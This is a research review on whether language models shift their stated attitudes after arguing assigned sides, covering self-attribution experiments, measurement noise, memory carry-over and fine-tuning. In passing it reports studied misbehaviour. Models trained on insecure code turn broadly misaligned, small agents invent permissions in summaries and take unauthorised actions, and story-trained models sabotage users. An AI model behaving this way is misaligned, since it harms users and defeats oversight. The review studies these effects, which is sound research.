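The payment effect appeared when the researchers made the model reason in stages. In the version based on Festinger, the model listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for a conflict with her behaviour, drafted three ways to resolve it and picked one. One character, Priya, decided that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. In the instructions for this step, the researchers also told the model that people typically rationalise what they have done rather than reverse it, which comes close to supplying the answer. In the version based on Bem, the model considered what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation she was in, and what such a person would do.

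Even then, the simulations needed a lot of adjustment. Some characters treated turning the pegs as meditation and enjoyed it, and others were content to help a stressed experimenter whatever the pay. The researchers wrote into the characters' memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little, and kept adjusting each version until it reproduced the known results. Simulations built this way could hardly fail, so they don't test the theories. They do show that three different lines of reasoning can lead a model to much the same ratings, and that the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which one a model followed, if any.

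### When the answer is the model's own

Cummins and colleagues argue that dissonance would require the model to distinguish text it generated from text the user provided, and that it doesn't do this, since all text in the context window influences the output. But how much a text influences a model can depend on who seems to have written it, and two other experiments found large differences of this kind.

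In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictitious second model that agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they had replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see it and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the advice disagreed, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

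Gemma's final answer still depended on the question, not just on the first answer it was shown. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced Gemma's correct first answer with the wrong one, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and a correct one 8.8% of the time. The effect was about as large with invented cities, whose latitudes Gemma could get only from a list in the prompt, so it did not arise because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights.

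The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. This pattern is hard to defend as sensible caution, because another model's answer is new evidence and should have had more influence than Gemma's own first answer, which adds no new information.

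Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found something similar with opinions. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as trolley problems and questions of privacy against security, and recorded each model's preferred position on a 7-point scale. Then they presented the dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, and described it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often the three older models came to favour that position over their original one.

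| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The models had never given these answers, so telling them they had was enough to produce the effect. GPT-4o, the model in the Putin study, nearly always adopted a position described as its own and rarely adopted one without that claim. The effect was much weaker in five newer models, which adopted a position described as their own 12% to 42% of the time. The gap between answers attributed to them and answers attributed to another AI ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch connect the decline with efforts to train models not to agree too readily. The newer models they tested also tend to be more capable, so either difference could explain it.

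They also tested the phrase that introduced the planted answer, "Note that your previous answer was". On a sample of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6% of the time with the full phrase, 24.2% without "Note that", 13.3% without "your" and 10.8% with neither. Across the four models tested, "your" had a reliable effect and "Note that" did not. But GPT-4o's rate was high only when both were present, which suggests that it may have read the sentence partly as a hint about how to answer. A person might do the same if an examiner mentioned her previous answer just before repeating a question.

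Telling models that a position was their own made them more likely to adopt it, but not more likely to keep it when challenged. After a counterargument for its original answer, GPT-4o kept the planted position about 24% of the time, whether the researchers had called it GPT-4o's own, the user's or another AI's. If GPT-4o were driven to stand by its own commitments, it should have kept the position labeled as its own more often than the others.

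These findings weaken the idea that authorship makes no difference to a model, but they do not contradict the experiments by Cummins and colleagues. A bare position on a scale contains no arguments, so its supposed source is almost the only thing that can give it weight, whereas a 600-word essay contains many arguments whoever wrote it. A previous answer is also the model's stated view on the question it is answering again, while an essay written on request is not. A model may therefore repeat its own answers and still respond to an essay it wrote as it would to anyone else's. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask Gemma to argue for anything. In a separate experiment, Wang and Koch had copies of a model argue for assigned positions, but measured only how another copy responded to the arguments, not whether the arguing copies changed their own views.

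### A design that would separate the three

To separate the effects of content, authorship and choice, researchers would have to vary all three in one experiment. They could prepare two versions of each essay request, one offering the model a choice and the other ordering it to write. Both would give the same reason for wanting that side, and neither would insist. The researchers would first use both versions to collect favourable, hostile and neutral essays from the model, then paste the same essays into new conversations, pairing each essay with both versions. Half of these conversations would present the essay as the model's own reply, and the other half would say that another AI had received the request and written the essay. The model would then rate the essay's subject.

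A model with the same weights computes the same probabilities for its next answer whenever the conversation is the same word for word, whether it generated the essay itself or a researcher pasted it in. Pasting in the essays therefore does not make the "own essay" conditions artificial. It also puts identical essays in every condition, so essay quality cannot differ between them. Lehr and colleagues could address that problem only by having Claude rate the essays.

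In the table, "basic" means the shift that any one-sided essay produces, compared with a neutral essay under the same conditions.

| Explanation | Own essay, choice | Own essay, order | Other AI's essay, choice | Other AI's essay, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content alone | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Consistency with its own text | Larger | Larger | Basic | Basic |
| Dissonance, or something like it | Larger | Basic | Basic | Basic |
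| Pattern learned from dissonance research | Larger | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Free essays seem more sincere | Larger | Basic | Larger | Basic |
| Stated need or insistence in the old prompts | Basic | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Pleasing the person who asks | Basic | Basic or larger | Basic | Basic or larger |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If content causes most of the shift and consistency adds a little, all four conditions would show a shift, with a slightly larger one in the first two. To separate the effect of content alone from that of the stated need or the insistence, researchers would have to restore the original wording one phrase at a time and see whether the difference between choice and order returned.

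The experiment would have to be large. If ratings varied as much as in the GPT-4o study, 150 conversations per condition would give roughly a 78% chance of detecting a choice effect of the original size that occurred only with the model's own favourable essays. For hostile essays, the chance would be about 50%. With 300 conversations per condition, the chances would rise to about 97% and 80%.

Dissonance and a learned copy of it predict the same ratings in all four conditions. The subject of the essay helps only a little in telling them apart. Dissonance should appear only when the essay contradicts the model's starting view, and GPT-4o was close to neutral on Putin overall, but a model that had thoroughly learned the textbook account would show the same restriction. A more decisive test would be to train two otherwise identical models, with all descriptions of dissonance experiments removed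 from the training text of one. If only the other model responded to being offered a choice, the effect would have come from those descriptions.

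## Measuring a model's attitude within one conversation and across conversations

Lehr and colleagues measured GPT-4o's attitude to Putin by asking it for ratings on a 7-point scale right after it wrote its essay, in the same conversation. They might have found a larger or smaller shift with a different kind of question. They would have found no shift in a new conversation, unless something had carried the essay over into it.

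### Ratings, probabilities, choices and actions

A language model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it may rate the same policy 3 in one conversation and 5 in the next. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out that the frequencies of the answers are an unbiased estimate of the model's probabilities. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a hundred of them estimate the average to within about 0.2 points. But an average of 4 can come from a hundred fours or from fifty ones and fifty sevens. A hundred ratings from one model measure how that model answers that question, unlike ratings from a hundred students, which come from a sample of people.

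A quicker method is to read the probabilities directly. Before it writes anything, a model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. For seven of their eight models, Wang and Koch took the log-probabilities ℓ of the digits 1 to 7 at the point where the answer belongs, and rescaled them so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}e^{\ell_j}}.$$

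One request then gives the probability of each possible answer. A researcher can see, for example, that the probability of answering 2 has dropped from 90% to 60%, even though 2 is still the most likely answer. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Wang and Koch estimated them from 20 sampled answers.

The method fails when the first token is not the answer. A model that begins "As an AI model I cannot" has put its probability on "As", and the researchers in the commonsense study discarded such tokens. If a model refuses more often after one kind of essay than after another, the remaining answers are not comparable. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test by its first token and 50.8%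 by its written answer, while for one Mistral model the two scores were almost equal. These are small, old models. Newer models that reason in writing before they answer have a related problem, because their answer probabilities depend on the reasoning they happened to write.

Forced choices are easy to score but hide how strong a preference is. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts a belief as changed when a yes becomes a no, and acknowledges that ratings could detect smaller shifts. If researchers record only the likelier answer, they miss a drop from 95% yes to 55% yes but record a drop from 51% to 49% as a reversal.

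A forced choice can also produce a preference where there was hardly any. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. Stated preferences predicted forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better once the neutral answers were removed. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. If a model went from "depends" to "in favour" after writing an essay, its stated evaluation would have changed, but a forced choice could easily miss the change.

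A model's actions can show whether its attitude affects anything besides its survey answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The choice therefore had a consequence, though it is unclear how, if at all, a tedious task is bad for a model. Actions are harder to interpret than ratings, however, because a model can pick a tool for many reasons unrelated to its view of a policy.

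### Wording, order and point of view

Wang and Koch gave some of their moral dilemmas two new wordings each. Depending on the model, the most likely answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. The ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.87. A single rating is therefore a poor measure of a model's absolute position, but comparing two groups that get the same wording can still be sound.

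Several of the 20 models that chose between tasks strongly favoured an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the bias so that they could remove it. In an essay experiment, a constant preference for option A would affect all groups equally and cancel out when the groups are compared. But the preference might not be constant, because an essay may make a model undecided, and an undecided model may rely more on position.

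*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested the effect of point of view using 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view, once while playing the poster and once as an outside observer. All eight were more resistant to persuasion as observers. Neither version asked for the model's own opinion, since in the first the model was playing a role. Still, the result suggests that "has this changed your view?" and "would this change the writer's view?" should not be treated as the same question. In the first-person version, the models' agreement with the real posters was only slightly better than chance.

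### Ten rounds of debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, published in November 2025, Jiayi Geng and colleagues measured a model's attitudes through both its stated answers and its actions. They asked the model a question, gave it a task that filled its context window, and asked the same question again. In two of the tasks, the model talked with another company's model for up to ten rounds. Either the two tried to convince each other, or one tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. These conversations were about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a model might refuse as unsafe. In the other two tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the same material on the web. Afterwards it answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

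The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer changed. The first number in each cell is for stated beliefs and the second for actions.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
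| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated belief more often than its action, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. Across conversations of different lengths, stated beliefs changed early and actions changed more as the rounds went on.

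The figures for actions need some caution. In one scenario, a model working at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant whose documents were missing. The model that Geng and colleagues used as a judge scored this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official with liberal views on immigration would probably have refused too. In another scenario, a model allowed a street performance with noise limits, monitoring and an early finish. This closely resembled the compromise that the researchers had written as the neutral answer, but the judge could only choose between support and opposition, and scored it as support.

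### Which side each model argued

Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the two models disagreed. For the safety requests, for example, one model was willing to help and the other refused. In the debate prompt, they told each model that the other would start with an opposing view, and invited it to argue for "why your view is correct". So each model defended its own position rather than being assigned the opposite one.

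This makes the experiment nearly the reverse of the Putin study. If arguing for a position makes a model favour it more, the debate should have strengthened GPT-5's support for its original answer. But GPT-5 gave up that answer in more than half of the cases, so the opponent's arguments had more effect than any self-persuasion. If GPT-5 conceded partway through, some of its later messages may also have supported the other side.

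Comparing the persuasion and debate tasks gives only weak evidence of how much self-persuasion kept GPT-5 from changing its stated belief. That belief changed in 55% of cases when GPT-5 was defending its own view in a debate, and in 61% to 73%, depending on the technique, when the other model was only trying to persuade it. The other three models do not show this pattern. DeepSeek changed slightly more often after a debate than after any persuasion technique, and the other two changed about equally often in both tasks. The persuading model also had different instructions in the two tasks. A better comparison would have one copy of a model write its half of the debate while another copy only reads the opponent's half.

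### A score that counts noise as change

Geng and colleagues also asked for ratings from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Since a move away from the first answer can go up or down, they adjusted the direction:

$$\text{score} = s\,(y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}}), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_{\text{before}} < 50\\ -1 & \text{if } y_{\text{before}} > 50 \end{cases}$$

A positive score means that a model has moved away from its original side. A model that goes from 30 to 55 scores +25. One that goes from 80 to 60 scores +20, because the score reverses the sign of the change when the model starts high. After debates, the average score was 29.2 for GPT-5, 19.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 18.0 for DeepSeek and 13.4 for GPT-OSS.

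The first answer determines which direction of change counts as positive, but that answer is partly chance. For example, a model's ratings of some policy might average exactly 50 but vary from one request to the next. Whether it first answers 42 or 58, its next answer will average 50, so it will score +8 on average. The score is positive in both cases even though the model has not changed.

If the ratings follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score without any real change is

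$$2\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu-50}{\sigma}\right),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With a standard deviation of 10 points, this gives:

| Model's true average rating | Average score with no change |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 4.8 |
| 70 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 0.1 |

Noise therefore matters most for questions where a model is nearly undecided. This much noise could not explain GPT-5's 29 points, but it could explain a good part of GPT-OSS's 13.

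Yes-or-no answers have the same weakness. If a model gives its usual answer with probability *p* each time, it will contradict itself on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the questions it is asked twice. At *p* = 0.8 that is 32%. GPT-OSS's rate of 24.4% is what we would expect from a model that gives its usual answer 86% of the time and is never persuaded. GPT-5's rate of 54.7% is harder to explain this way, since even a model that answered at random would reverse itself only 50% of the time.

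Choosing questions on which two models disagree adds to the problem. Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time. If it happened to comply when the researchers were looking for disagreements, it will probably refuse next time, and the refusal will look like an effect of the debate. This is regression to the mean, which also affects people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people who first gave high ratings and received no persuasion gave about the same ratings five minutes later, but lower ones more than two weeks later.

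### Asking twice with nothing in between

Researchers can account for regression to the mean by including a control group that answers the same questions twice without a debate. They must choose this group's questions by the same rule they use for the other groups, so that its answers regress as much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of people who believed a conspiracy theory, the control participants met the same entry requirement but talked with the AI about something else. Their belief fell by only 1.40 points, so regression could not explain the much larger effect of talking about the theory.

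Geng and colleagues report no group of this kind alongside their main figures. The web research task gives some reassurance about the survey questions, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs afterward and so can't have been answering them at random. This result doesn't cover the moral dilemmas and safety requests, where the large shifts occurred.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, show how much such a group can matter. They asked three small models for their position on a controversial claim, tried to change it, and asked again. Without a persuasion tactic, GPT-4.1 nano still changed its position in 80% of trials, Mistral Nemo in 38% and Llama 3.1 8B in 87%. Random answers cannot fully explain the two rates well above 50%, so something in the procedure pushed the models to switch. Repeating the question may be enough if a model responds as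 if its first answer was wrong. Appeals to authority raised the share of lasting changes in GPT-4.1 nano from 52% to 69%, but without the comparison, the researchers might have credited persuasion with all 69%.

A change counted as lasting if it survived eight unrelated questions and answers. In a typical condition, GPT-4.1 nano changed under persuasion but lost the change by then in between a fifth and a quarter of all trials. The persuasive message was still in the context window, however, so this tests whether other text dilutes the message's influence, not whether the model would hold the view without it.

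### What reaches the next conversation

If a model's weights haven't changed, its answers in a new conversation have the same distribution before and after it writes an essay in another conversation. Individual answers still vary, so one answer from before the essay and one from after can differ by chance. A reliable difference between two large batches of answers would have another cause, such as a model update or an active memory feature. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after each task and left it to later research to test whether they persisted.

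With a memory feature on, any shift in a new conversation depends on the wording of the stored material. After an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, an assistant might store any of these notes:

- "Wrote a persuasive essay for higher fees at the user's request."
- "The case for higher fees is stronger than the case against."
- "The user supports higher fees."

Only the second note records the essay's conclusion as the model's own view. The third could lead the model to give the same rating because it is agreeing with the user, a failure that *PersistBench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy. An experimenter cannot distinguish these cases from the rating alone, so the data must include the notes.

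*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that common memory systems often remove the personal context of a preference and store it as a general instruction. A memory system could similarly store a requested essay as somebody's opinion. Some systems store opinions on purpose. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), an agent stores a view such as "Python is the best general-purpose language for data science" with a confidence of 0.70, and adjusts that number as it encounters new facts.

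A summary can also carry a model's conclusion into a new context. When a long task fills the context window, software can have the model summarise its work, delete most of the history and continue from the summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the prompt that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses to request this summary, including "key decisions made". Codex then presents the summary in the next context as the work of another language model. Models can give less weight to an answer they believe came from another model, so this label might weaken the conclusion's influence.

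Researchers have also begun to store conversations in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. The system in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) saves the average change that a conversation caused in these values and adds it back in a later conversation on a similar subject. With such a memory, the essay could influence the model in a later conversation even if none of the essay's text were in the context window.

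### Tests of carry-over

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had a model write an assigned essay, store its own note about the essay, and then rate the essay's subject in a new conversation. Several experiments have tested parts of this procedure.

In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark in an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, and the assistant then wrote notes on the chat. Across five models, the notes recorded the remark as a trait of the user in 78% to 100% of cases. The researchers then measured how often the assistant, in a later conversation, left out information that the user needed for a decision. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the omission rate rose clearly only for DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points. Gemini's omission rate was 16% with an empty context and 27% after a chat without the remark, so a comparison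 with an empty context would have exaggerated the note's effect. Models readily turn a single remark into a lasting note, but the note can have little effect on later answers.

Dabas and colleagues found much larger effects in a test they designed to produce such effects. They gave models memories of a user's private habits, such as always buying the cheapest option, along with professional tasks to which the habits did not apply. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of critical tool settings changed for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

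*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied small open models that sometimes invented a permission or restriction when summarising their own work. Chu reran each task from the point of the summary, either keeping the false sentence or replacing it with neutral filler of about the same length. In an unplanned analysis, removing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The planned test, on invented restrictions, showed no clear effect. The method suits the study of attitudes well because it changes only the sentence and keeps everything else the same.

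The closest test of a carried-over opinion is still Wang and Koch's, in which they planted an answer and described it as the model's own. Newer models adopted the answer much less often than GPT-4o did, which suggests that a stored conclusion might now have less influence than in 2024. But those models had written no arguments for the planted answer. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) collected 2,400 series of conversations to study how opinions change over several sessions, and found that the models that adapt most to their users resist drift poorly. The benchmark's three subjects do not include assigned advocacy.

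### A procedure for a sound test

1. Choose 40 policy questions on which the model leans one way but not to the end of the scale. Use one batch of fresh conversations to choose the questions and a second batch as the baseline, so that chance answers in the first do not distort the comparison.
2. Assign new conversations at random to an essay for the policy, an essay against it, or an essay of the same length on an unrelated subject.
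3. Ask for the rating once, after the essay. The baseline comes from other conversations, so the context contains no earlier answer for the model to repeat or correct.
4. Use two wordings and reverse the scale in half of the conversations. In separate copies of each conversation, ask for a choice with a neutral option, and for an action such as dividing a budget.
5. Have the model write a note or summary after the essay, and put it into a new conversation that contains nothing else. Compare the rating with those that follow the same note with the sentences about the essay replaced by filler, a note from an unrelated essay, and no note.
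6. Write down the analysis in advance, and report refusals for every group.

An experiment that asks before and after in the same conversation also needs the group that answers twice without a task.

The number of questions matters more than the number of conversations about each. If the effect of an essay varies between questions with a standard deviation τ, and ratings of one question vary with a standard deviation σ, then the standard error of the average difference between two groups is

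$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{nT}}$$

for *T* questions and *n* conversations per question in each group. Take τ = 0.5 and σ = 1 on a 7-point scale. With 800 conversations per group about a single politician, the standard error is 0.50 points, if the aim is to learn about essays in general and not only about him. With 20 conversations on each of 40 questions, also 800 per group, it is 0.09.

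The second plan would have about a 90% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 points, which is enough for effects as large as those of GPT-4o's essays about Putin. Detecting an increase of 0.15 points, about the size of the smaller of the two increases that came with the choice wording, would take about 160 questions.

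## Training a model to argue assigned sides

Fine-tuning a model on assigned essays, unlike having it write one, could change the views it expresses in every later conversation. Researchers could test this by asking for its views in new conversations before and after training, and by training another copy on neutral text for comparison. Nobody seems to have published such a test by December 2026, for essays or debate speeches. The closest evidence comes from models trained for other purposes.

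### Debate training and persuasion training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to defend whichever answer they assigned to a question about a short story. One copy of the model defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one, while a judge model saw only the parts of the story that they quoted. The debater first learned to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4. It then wrote its own speeches, and training made it more likely to produce those that left the judge confident in its side.

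Judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate. Arnesen and his colleagues measured how often debaters won and how often the judge was right, but not what the trained debater thought when nobody had assigned it a side. Its opinions would have been hard to study with these questions, which concern matters such as why a fictional family is travelling through space.

The method gives a reason to expect little drift. In the self-play stage, each comparison was between two speeches for the same side of the same question, so training selected for better speeches without favouring either side. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has measured the drift.

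Newer work also leaves the question open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about models that earn high scores without doing the task as intended. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one model plays both a problem solver and its opponent, but the training updates use only the solver's turns, so the model never learns to reproduce the opposing case. This should prevent most drift towards that case.

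*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) is closer to a direct test. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless persuasive text, then raised various topics without asking it to persuade anyone. Its score for unprompted persuasion rose from 59 to 72 on harmless matters of opinion and from 23 to 59 on conspiracy theories, but did not rise on controversial claims, where it was already 78. The trained model often took a definite stance for or against a claim. The persuasive style therefore carried over into ordinary conversation, but these scores don't measure whether the model moved towards the positions in its training text.

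Other researchers studied the trained model's output or its effect on an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users while telling them to stay truthful. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured attitude change in the people a trained model was trying to persuade. Neither result shows what the models would say about the same subjects when they aren't asked to persuade anyone.

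### Documents that treat a claim as true

Training text can implant beliefs about facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that each treated one of 24 false claims as true. For each claim, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared it with a copy that had only a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

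Some tests didn't include the false claim. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained and the prompted models generally used the claim in these tasks. But when the researchers told the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, the trained models mostly kept the claim, while the prompted ones often dropped it. The trained models also kept the claim through four rounds of argument with Claude, and often argued back.

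Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Unlike assigned essays, these documents present the claim as settled and give no sign that anyone assigned it. Training on diverse documents also produced beliefs that generalised better than training on paraphrases did, so ten thousand essays in one format might implant a belief less effectively than ten thousand varied documents. But "fees should rise" contradicts no basic knowledge, so implausibility would do little to stop a model from adopting it.

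In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers put a false claim in the system prompt of each training example to teach the model to believe the claim when a prompt stated it. This worked better than prompting a model without that training, but under sustained objections these models abandoned the belief more easily than models given ordinary document training. The comparison is uneven because these models were trained on 200 to 500 documents per claim, and the ordinary ones on 10,000.

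### Partisan answers

Attitudes can also shift. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers leaned right, one leaned left and one was balanced, and all were written in dry academic prose. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about subjects the training didn't cover, such as criminal justice and health, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change in score across ten subject areas.

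| Training answers | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning | +0.19 |
| Balanced | −0.05 |
| Right-leaning, plus an equal amount of general assistant data | −0.02 |
| Left-leaning, plus an equal amount of general assistant data | +0.10 |

The shift was smaller on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, which needed no judge to score. Before training, GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Right-leaning training reduced this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training widened it to 0.072. However, on eight open questions that asked "What do you think about" a particular group, the right-trained model expressed extreme views in 28% of its answers, while the original model expressed none.

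Training on balanced answers also shifted the model's views. GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, so answers that treated both sides fairly may have pulled it towards the middle. In a replication with Google's Gemma 3, balanced answers moved the model right by 0.06, at least as far as right-leaning answers did (0.04).

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt. Left-leaning answers reproduced about three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. Right-leaning answers reproduced almost none, and on criminal justice they moved the model left by 0.11, whereas fine-tuning had moved it right by 0.31. A shift within one conversation is therefore a poor predictor of the size, and sometimes the direction, of the effect of training on the same text.

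Fine-tuning doesn't always change a model's political answers as expected. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one trained to favour teams from coastal American cities and the other to favour teams from southern ones. The two gave similar answers to most of nine political questions and didn't show the predicted liberal and conservative leanings. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on answers to questions further from the training topics.

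Training on expository text can also change which political positions a model adopts. According to *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Qwen3-8B adopted left-leaning positions in debates 16.2 percentage points more often than right-leaning ones. The gap fell to 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and disappeared after training on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

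In Graham and colleagues' data, the user asked a neutral question and the assistant gave a slanted answer as its own view. This is closer to sincere assertion than to assigned advocacy, where the assistant slants its answer because the user asked it to.

### When the training data includes the request

The best evidence on how users' requests affect what a model learns comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They trained another model on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model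 did not become broadly misaligned. They suggested that this was because the request gave the assistant a reason other than bad intentions to write insecure code.

The request seems to have hidden part of the effect rather than prevented all of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they added wording that resembled the training requests to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the hidden effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

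Replications with other models have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one in which only 2 of 12 models became consistently misaligned, and another in which training on insecure code had a detectable effect even when the user had requested insecure code.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on the same idea. Each training example includes an instruction asking for an unwanted trait, and the model is later used without that instruction. In one test, the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came before the insecure code in training, broad misalignment almost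 disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. By analogy, a model trained on labelled essays might keep a one-sided style without adopting the essays' opinions.

Clearly presenting a behaviour as part of a story or an assignment does not always stop a model from adopting it more widely. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write stories that involved sabotage, and the assistant began to sabotage users in conversations with a matching trigger. Without such stories in its training, it did so less than 1% of the time, even with rude users. The stories explained their characters' conduct as well as an assignment explains an essay's argument, but the trait still spread to the assistant.

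### Why a request might limit the change

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training text less surprising. Fine-tuning usually minimises the loss

$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the training text *y* after the prompt *x*. If the model already expects the text, the loss is small and there is little to correct. For a single token with probability *p*, the upward push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*.

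Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 10% of the time when a user asks whether fees should rise, and begins a favourable essay 95% of the time when a user asks for one. Training on the favourable text pushes the model toward it with a strength of 0.90 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so asking for the essay reduces the push by a factor of 18.

Another of their experiments supports this account. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. A similar attempt with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

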